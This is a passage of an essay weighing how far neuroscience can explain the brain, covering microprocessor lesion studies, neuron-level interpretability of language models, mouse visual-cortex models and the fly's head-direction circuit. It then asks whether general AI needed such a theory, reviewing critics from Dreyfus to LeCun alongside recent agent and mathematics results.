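They first tried lesions, disabling the transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. A further 186 each stopped only one game. None of these is specialised for a particular game such as *Donkey Kong*. Each helps with simple operations such as addition, which the games use differently. A neuroscientist who found brain cells with similar effects might still conclude that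 some were *Donkey Kong* neurons.

Next, Jonas and Kording measured tuning, as neuroscientists do when they look for cells that respond most to vertical edges. They measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, but none of the five examples they examined had a direct role in setting the brightness.

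Statistics on groups of transistors gave results much like those from brains. Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, yet a model that treated them as independent was very bad at predicting what 64 of them did together. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves. These rhythms were by-products of the computation. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

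The most successful method compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the switch between reading from memory and writing to it. Both are real and important parts of the design. However, Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six signals with 25 they already knew, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

### Is the chip a fair test?

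Jonas and Kording themselves raised the objection that a brain is not a processor. Neurons are slow and noisy and work in parallel, and each has far more inputs than a transistor. They replied that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has a few thousand parts, all of one physical type, it behaves identically every time, and the experimenters could measure and change anything in it.

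That reply is only partly convincing. A processor is a general-purpose machine, and the instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the game cartridge, so no study of the chip's transistors could have found them. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no equivalent of the cartridge, so a lesion in a brain may reveal more about a behaviour than a lesion in a chip. Jonas and Kording also studied only the first seconds of three games. They acknowledged that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain adders.

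The experiment therefore shows that unlimited data and standard methods can produce results that look publishable but explain very little, not that brains are beyond understanding. It also supports Cannon's argument about copying, since the connectome and exact knowledge of what a transistor does were enough to make a working copy of the chip, without a theory of how it runs *Donkey Kong*.

### Reading a trained network

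An artificial neural network is a better comparison in one respect, because nobody designs its inner workings. Training adjusts the strengths of its connections, or weights, somewhat as experience adjusts synapses. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. Anyone can read the trained network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that nobody they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

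Lillicrap and Kording proposed that understanding requires a compact description. A useful one would let a programmer write an equally good network without training it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. People have written many books of advice about Go, but any short set of rules for it leaves out a great deal that would improve a player's game. They expected a brain to be more like Go, because most of what it knows comes from a complicated world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which no one could work out from a general principle.

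Like Kurzweil, they pointed to the small size of the genome, but they were less hopeful. They concluded that people may come to understand the brain's rules for growth and learning, but not everything the brain learns by following them. They therefore advised neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

Requiring an explanation to be compact may be asking too much. A long catalogue, such as a mechanic's manual, is useful for many purposes if each entry makes sense. In 2026, researchers began to produce something like this for language models.

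Interpretability researchers had given up on describing models neuron by neuron. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One neuron in an image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these concepts into cleaner features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a model's computations can be described with as few neurons as features.

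In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in one open language model about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things turn out to have started with one thing and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

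Two studies in November supported it. In Tigges, Kowal and colleagues' *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons. A second model, given only the description, was 95% accurate at telling whether a passage made the neuron fire or was random text. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts, because it is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, adds the name "John" in both cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

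### What the labels leave out

Random text is an easy comparison for testing a description of a neuron. The description "Colorado" might separate the passages that activate a neuron from random ones quite well, even if the neuron responded to every western US state. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong writer argued that descriptions should instead have to predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations better than someone who just reads the prompt.

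The number of neurons involved is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even with a perfect one-line label for every neuron, a full account of how the largest model produced one token would take 286,000 lines, plus an explanation of how the neurons work together.

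Plausible explanations can also be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running a method on a random network is a useful check for the same reason that shuffling a fly's connectome is.

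Being able to control a system can also give a false impression of understanding it. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that steering a model's behaviour through individual neurons worked about as well as methods that need special training. But most of the techniques it examined for removing dangerous knowledge from a model appeared only to hide it. An engineer who checked only the model's answers would have thought the techniques had worked.

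So Lillicrap and Kording were too pessimistic about whether people could interpret the parts of a trained network, but nobody has yet found the compact description they asked for. Their mistake is mildly encouraging for brain science, because it shows that experts can overestimate how tangled a system is. However, researchers interpreted those parts by replaying identical inputs, switching off any neuron they liked and retraining whole networks, none of which they can do with a mouse's brain.

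### Predicting what a mouse's neurons will do

Neuroscientists have made their clearest progress in prediction. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the animals watched videos. They trained the shared core of an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. To model a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts that account for where the animal is looking, how alert it is and what each neuron responds to.

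They scored the model with a normalised correlation:

score = correlation between predicted and recorded activity ÷ highest correlation a perfect model could reach

The division allows for noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the typical neuron scored above 0.65, while a network trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. Squaring 0.65 gives about 0.42, so the model captured roughly two fifths of the predictable variation.

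The model also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other artificial images, although it had been trained only on natural videos, so it is unlikely to have just memorised what videos usually look like. For neurons that strongly prefer edges at a certain angle, its estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. The researchers then applied the model to the mouse in which the MICrONS project had mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex. Using only the preferences the model had learned for each neuron, they could assign neurons to 11 anatomical types with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance. Related studies used the same preferences to help predict which neurons connect.

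But the model is itself a large trained network, so in a sense Wang and colleagues replaced one system nobody could explain with another. It covers only part of the visual system, in mice whose heads are held still. Its main advantage is that researchers can run as many experiments on it as they like, including after the mouse has died.

In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) tried to get from prediction to explanation by removing parts of a model until its predictions got worse. They worked on an easier problem, predicting responses to still images in the first visual area of the cortex. A network with four layers explained 73% of the predictable variation in mouse neurons' responses. A two-layer network did nearly as well, and a separate tiny model for each neuron explained 71%. An older kind of model, which treats a neuron as a single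 filter, explained 31%.

The tiny models were simple enough to analyze. Some neurons respond similarly to any patch of the same texture. In the models, most of this tolerance appeared in the last step, when the neuron combines features from across an area of the image, whereas the traditional view is that it builds up gradually from stage to stage. The models' result is a specific hypothesis about how the cells work, though the real cortex might produce the same responses in another way.

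One way to test a model of this kind is to use it to control neural activity. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers trained a network on recorded responses, used it to design new images, and tested those images on the same neurons. They also found that neurons in the MICrONS wiring data tend to be more tolerant of changes in an image than the neurons that send them signals.

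### A theory that came before the circuit

The best example of a full explanation comes from the fly. An animal walking in the dark needs to keep track of which way it is facing. Decades ago, theorists trying to explain cells in rodents that fire when the head points in a particular direction proposed a circuit called a ring attractor. Each neuron in it stands for one direction, and the strength of the connection between two neurons depends on the angle between their directions, θⱼ and θₖ:

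W = J_I + J_E · cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

J_I is negative and inhibits every neuron equally, while J_E sets how strongly neurons with similar directions excite each other. With suitable values, a single bump of activity forms on the ring and stays in place until the animal turns. Theorists suggested that additional "shift" neurons push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise during a turn.

Nobody could check the wiring in rodents, but recordings from a doughnut-shaped region of the fly's brain showed a bump of activity that behaved as the theory required. For instance, the bump followed a landmark, persisted when the landmark disappeared, and settled on one of two landmarks when both were present (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017, *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*). Researchers later found two groups of shift neurons, connected much as the theorists had suggested.

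The fly's ring also works with fewer neurons than theorists had thought necessary. They expected the bump in a small ring to drift towards a few favoured directions, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) reports no such drift in the flies that performed best. The paper also proves that a ring of N neurons can hold any direction if J_E has one of N − 3 exact values, which for six neurons are 12, 4 and 2.4. However, a small ring is more sensitive to noise and to errors in its settings.

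The locust's version of the circuit is wired differently. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled both and found that the locust's can also work as a ring attractor. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns, while the locust's is less affected by noise. In Marr's terms, the two insects solve the same problem with the same algorithm but implement it differently. Someone with only the two wiring diagrams might have concluded that the circuits did different things.

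This circuit was unusually easy to explain. It tracks one number, which experimenters can measure by watching the fly, and they knew from a theory what to look for. Jonas and Kording had no such help with the chip. The neighbouring region, the fan-shaped body, is larger and harder to explain. According to *Mapping the fly’s ‘brain in the brain’*, its wiring suggests ways in which the fly could work out its direction of travel and choose a goal, but many of these ideas still need recordings to confirm them.

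### When the data arrived and the argument continued

Good theories and good data can still fail to settle a question. Two leading theories of consciousness, for example, differ on which brain regions matter most. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly at the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely in a sudden burst called ignition, and that the prefrontal cortex is central to this process.

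*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a joint test that supporters of both theories agreed on with neutral researchers. They wrote down in advance what would count as passing. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people with scanners, magnetic sensors or implanted electrodes while they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

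Each theory got some things right. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicts, but the theory also requires areas there to stay synchronised, and they did not. The prefrontal cortex carried information about whether the picture was a face or an object, but little about which way a face was turned. The second ignition that workspace theory predicts when a picture disappears was generally absent. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that weak measurements can't easily explain this absence, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared.

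The researchers did not declare a winner, and workspace supporters published their own interpretation. Ferrante and colleagues had anticipated this. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which nobody can yet test directly, and a proposal about which parts of the brain implement that core. If the proposal fails, supporters can change it and keep the core. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another planned test, in mice and non-human primates. The test may rule out more versions of both theories, but it can't settle the matter unless their supporters say which results would make them give up the core.

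### How the complexity brake has held up

Two months after Allen and Greaves published their essay, Kording (2011) forecast in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that molecular tools might improve even faster than computers, and that the bottleneck would shift from obtaining data to interpreting it. This shift has largely happened for the fly's wiring, but researchers studying mammals are still short of data as well.

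This fits the complexity brake, but other results don't. The fly's compass, the tiny models of visual neurons and the neurons of language models all turned out to be simpler than experts had assumed. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) illustrates how this can happen with an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring confines its activity to six dimensions. Anyone who judged such a network by its number of neurons would greatly overestimate how much there is to explain.

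Difficulty seems to depend more on whether the thing under study has a short description than, as Allen and Greaves proposed, on how far research has already gone. The fly's heading is a single number, while what a person knows about balloons, clowns and everything else may have no short description. If so, research should slow least for inborn circuits and rules of learning, and most for the contents of an educated mind.

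These examples are a biased sample, because successes get published while circuits that nobody can explain attract less attention. No one has measured whether each step in understanding the brain takes more work than the last. The brake is therefore a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when we will have a theory of the brain, but it is not evidence that we never will.

How much this matters depends on the goal. Engineers who decode speech need only prediction, and they already have it. To restore sight, they need to control neural activity. A model like Wang and colleagues' might eventually let them search for good stimulation patterns on a computer, but at present it predicts responses to videos, not to electrical stimulation. People who want to copy a brain need to understand its parts, as the makers of the chip simulator understood the chip's parts, but they may not need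 to understand thought.

An explanation of how the brain works is harder to do without when the goal is to write a particular memory into a brain or to find out whether a copied brain would be conscious, because neither task has a large set of correct answers from which a program could learn. Allen and Greaves thought general AI also required a deep explanation of human cognition. AI researchers have since tested that assumption by trying to build general AI without one.

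## Building general AI without a theory of the brain

Allen and Greaves's assumption turned out to be wrong for a great deal of mental work. AI systems now write software, discuss almost any subject and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. Engineers built these systems without first working out how people think. They trained very large artificial neural networks on human writing and then rewarded them for solving problems. People still disagree about how much further this method will go.

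### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Early AI researchers planned to describe intelligence before programming it. In the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, John McCarthy and three colleagues conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) complains that calling this a conjecture let them avoid supporting it or defining its terms. For decades, many researchers nevertheless followed it as a plan, writing down knowledge as facts and rules.

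The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that plan in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that common sense is mostly know-how, which people cannot list as facts. Even with a complete list, a program would still have to select the facts that matter at a given moment. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age and past results, but one day the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to a weed growing by the track. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but the program would then need another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end.

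Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Its staff added millions of facts and rules over the following decades, but the system never came close to an ordinary person's common sense.

Language models avoid the problem because nobody has to write rules for what is relevant. For each word it processes, a transformer model computes a score for every earlier word, and words with higher scores have more influence on what follows. Training sets the numbers used to compute the scores. A model trained on enough writing about horses, weeds and allergies can connect them without a written rule linking them.

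In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart were more sympathetic to neural networks. But they thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had human needs and emotions and a humanlike body. That prediction has failed for conversation and writing, probably because the networks were trained on text written by people, which already contained much of what those people had learned through their bodies.

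### How the training works

In the first stage, a model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each word (strictly, each token) from those before it. Its error on one word is

loss = −log p(the word that actually came next)

Suppose the text is "She left the ice cream in a hot car, and when she came back it had melted." A model that gives "melted" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Predicting "melted" reliably requires something that works like knowledge of heat and ice cream, so lowering the loss over trillions of words builds up a lot of such knowledge.

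Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program or another model scores them. In a simple version, training then changes the weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(attempt)

where the last term is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts are right and each right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to use whatever worked, such as splitting a problem into parts or checking a result, whether or not its makers thought of it.

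Neither stage contains a theory of cognition. The engineers still relied heavily on human brains, because the models learned from text that people had written, including their arguments, corrections and explanations. Harrell's decoder learned in a somewhat similar way from recordings of attempted speech.

### What AI borrowed from brain science

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives neuroscience much more credit. It says that the major leaps in AI originated in neuroscience. Its older examples are sound.

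| Idea | Finding about brains or behaviour | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | McCulloch and Pitts's model of a neuron as a logic gate, 1943 | Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1958 |
| Layers of local feature detectors | Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from visual cortex, from 1959 | Fukushima's neocognitron, 1980; LeCun's convolutional networks, 1989 |
| Learning from reward | A century of experiments on animal learning | Sutton's temporal-difference learning, 1988 |

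The more recent links between neuroscience and AI are weaker. Zador and colleagues say that attention in transformers draws on how the cortex allocates its resources to relevant inputs. The resemblance is real, but the Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 justified it by better translations and faster training on parallel hardware. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each weight, did not come from the brain either, and Francis Crick argued in 1989 that real neurons were unlikely to use it.

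Sometimes the influence ran from AI to neuroscience. The roadmap lists dopamine among the brain findings that have become concrete in reinforcement learning, but in that case the theory came from AI. Sutton published the algorithm in 1988, and in 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used recordings to show that dopamine neurons fire much like its error signal.

Researchers building general AI have taken a few broad ideas from brain science, most of them over forty years old, but almost nothing from the connectomes, probes and brain simulations that Kurzweil expected to supply the software.

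### Allen and Greaves on narrow programs

As evidence, Allen and Greaves pointed out in 2011 that AI programs were brittle. A chess program could not use its skill in any other game, and a medical program full of anatomical detail could not infer that a tightrope walker needs good balance. This was a fair description at the time. Today one language model can discuss the chess game, the diagnosis and the tightrope walker, so the objection that programs are confined to a single subject no longer holds.

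Performance is still very uneven, even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) finish research tasks that staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% success at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

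Some of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If staff had delegated only those two kinds of work and the agents had never improved, raising the share of monitoring from zero to 39% would still have lifted the overall success rate from 25% to 46%. The real change in mix was surely less extreme, and models did get better over those months, but the doubling is not a reliable measure of how much the agents' ability improved.

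The agents' weakness at serving code is also odd by human standards, because this is ordinary, if difficult, software engineering, and whoever writes the code can test whether it runs. Allen and Greaves expected programs to fail outside their speciality, but these failures occur among tasks that one research team does in the same week.

### Marcus on abstraction and reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the most specific account of what neural networks would fail to learn. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. A person soon sees that the output should equal the input, but the networks tended to answer 1110 when given 1111. Even binary numbers all end in 0, so the correct last digit had always been 0 in training. The networks had learned a pattern for each position and had no variable that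 could stand for any digit.

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus extended this into a list of ten problems. He argued that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, struggled with open-ended inference and could not be fully trusted. He recommended combining networks with programs that manipulate symbols.

Mathematics is a severe test of the reasoning part of this objection. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians generally considered it the most important open problem in their subject.

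The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Rubinstein ran a separate check of all 175,187 files. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

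Matching surface patterns alone cannot produce an argument like this, because Lean's kernel would have rejected it if any step were false. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months, and nobody outside the project can say how much of the strategy was his. OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results in October is better evidence of what AI can do without such guidance, because most of them came from a single prompt.

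The proof also partly supports Marcus's view, since Lean is the kind of symbolic program he wanted to combine with a network. AI systems have largely overcome his objection about reasoning for problems whose answers a program can check, partly through the combination he recommended, but his complaint about trust still applies.

People don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within two days, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses that it does not prove. Machines have established a result with certainty before anyone could explain it, and neuroscientists face the same situation with models that predict the activity of a mouse's neurons.

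### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, has argued that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. In a 2022 interview he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes the table. He thought this was too obvious for any text to explain, and that no language model, however large, would therefore learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering correctly when asked what would happen to the object.

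One right answer proves little, because a model could have picked it up from people discussing LeCun's example. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) provides a better test. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal there. So predicting sequences can produce a working model of whatever generates them, though a 64-square Othello board is far simpler than an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

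LeCun also had a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, and can never recover, the chance that n words in a row are all acceptable is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

which falls towards zero as the text gets longer. Applied to a proof of 17 million lines with a one-in-a-million chance of error in each, the formula gives about one chance in 24 million that the whole is correct. The Riemann proof is correct because the formula's assumption does not hold. A system that can test a line and rewrite it before going on does not accumulate errors in this way. Where there is nothing to test against, the formula still describes a real danger.

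LeCun's alternative is a network that predicts future states of the world in an abstract form, without predicting every word or pixel. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end. The objection has become much weaker for situations that people describe in text, but it remains serious for acting in the physical world.

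### Searle and Penrose

Better performance cannot refute the philosopher John Searle's argument, because he assumed perfect performance from the start. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Since a computer also only follows rules for symbols, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the room as a whole understands, even if the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

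If AGI means a system that can *do* what people do, it could be built even if Searle is right. His argument matters more to anyone who hopes that a copied brain would have a mind.

Roger Penrose's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) rests on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. Any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". G is true, but F cannot prove it. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, and that the mathematician's mind therefore cannot be a system like F or be reproduced by any computer. With his microtubule proposal, he tried to find physics in the brain that could do what no computation can.

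The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to describe their own reasoning.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against a popular version of Penrose's view, that computers would never do original mathematics. It does not refute Penrose's own view, because it is a proof inside a formal system, and he never said a machine could not find such proofs.

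### Learning after training

Zador and colleagues give the fullest current list of things AI still does badly, including learning from experience. Doctors improve as they see more patients, but most deployed models stop changing when their training ends. If engineers simply keep training a model on new material, it may lose some of what it had learned.

Companies work around this with external memory, letting a model search documents, keep notes, or hold a long history in its context window, the text it can consult while answering. Zador and colleagues reply that these methods simulate memory without changing what the model knows, and that the context window starts each new session empty.

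Changing how a model retains its earlier work can help a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. In 2026 OpenAI reported that two settings improved GPT-5.6's score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed a long history to fit in the context window. The model's weights stayed the same, so some of its apparent inability to learn came from losing access to its earlier work.

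Notes work well for facts and rules, but probably less well for skills that take months of practice, just as a person can't learn the violin by reading about it. The objection still holds for such skills, although a company that retrains its model every few months on pooled experience may be able to tolerate this limitation.

The objection about learning from few examples combines the question of how much data initial training takes with the question of how many examples a trained system needs to learn a new task. The gap in initial training is enormous. A child learns what a dog is from a handful of dogs, whereas a language model needs, in effect, the whole internet. But a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, as Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). That ability is more comparable to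 an adult learning a new card game than to a baby learning.

Energy use shows a similar gap. The roadmap puts the training of a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours, and the brain's power at about 20 watts. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, so one training run takes as much energy as roughly 14,000 brains use in that time, though a company can then run many copies of the trained model. Using the models can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. Such costs limit who can build and use AI, but they do not stop it from being general.

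### Bodies and kitchens

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that chess and calculus are easy for computers while walking and catching a ball are hard, the reverse of what people would expect. Zador and colleagues think this is still true. They write in their October 2026 draft that the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs rescuing, and that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

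One reason is a shortage of data. The internet contains trillions of words but very few records of how much force a hand uses to hold an egg. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and most robots have nothing comparable. Trial and error is also slow and expensive for robots because their mistakes can break things, whereas a model practising mathematics can fail a million times without damaging anything.

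The roadmap itself mentions successes that needed little brain science. Legged robots can now walk over natural terrain, and a drone controller has raced at the level of human champions. Engineers trained both using reinforcement learning in simulators, where the robots could crash as often as necessary. The method may also work for robot hands and kitchen tasks if simulators of soft and slippery objects become good enough, but nobody has shown that yet.

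This objection applies to AGI only under some definitions. A system that could do any cognitive task would count as AGI under the definition used here, even if it could not wash a dish.

### Errors without warning

A system that is usually right can still be hard to use if nobody knows when it is wrong. Zador and colleagues write that when a language model has little to go on, it makes things up fluently, with no internal signal that anything is wrong. The claim about the signal is too strong, because models can have one, though they do not always act on it. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could estimate quite well whether they would answer a question correctly, though the estimates were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task.

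Long projects make the problem worse. *SlopCodeBench* (March 2026) tests coding agents over many rounds of work on the same task, and finds that their code becomes wordier and its structure decays as the rounds go on. The paper is old by the standards of the field, but researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November study still complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

Checking matters even in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A mathematician can find a wrong sign, and Lean would have rejected a proof containing one. Most office work has no comparable automatic check.

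### Research without an answer key

The most interesting evidence of a remaining limit comes from CRUX, a group that tests agents on long tasks in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains the approach. CRUX first had an agent develop and publish a mobile app almost unaided. The group worries that tests in a sealed environment may not measure what people will use agents for.

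Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, applied this approach to AI research. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed since a model's training. The agent got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The papers' authors then graded its results as they would a conference submission.

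The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to those the human researchers had first tried. They then abandoned the ambitious ones after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

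The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which identified many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. A researcher might have started again, but the agents added caveats to the conclusions they already had.

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors gave the agents a median 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents did better at the engineering than the coauthors expected and, if anything, worse at the research.

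Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result applies to mid-2026 but may not hold in December.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite this study when they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. The way these models learn gives good reason to expect such a gap. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can reward a correct proof millions of times a day, but nobody has a program that can tell a fruitful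 research question from a dull one.

There is good evidence of a gap between AI's progress on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, but very little that the gap is growing. Researchers have many measurements of verifiable tasks. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence on open-ended tasks is two papers from one summer, too few to show a trend. There is also a hint of progress on open-ended tasks, as OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

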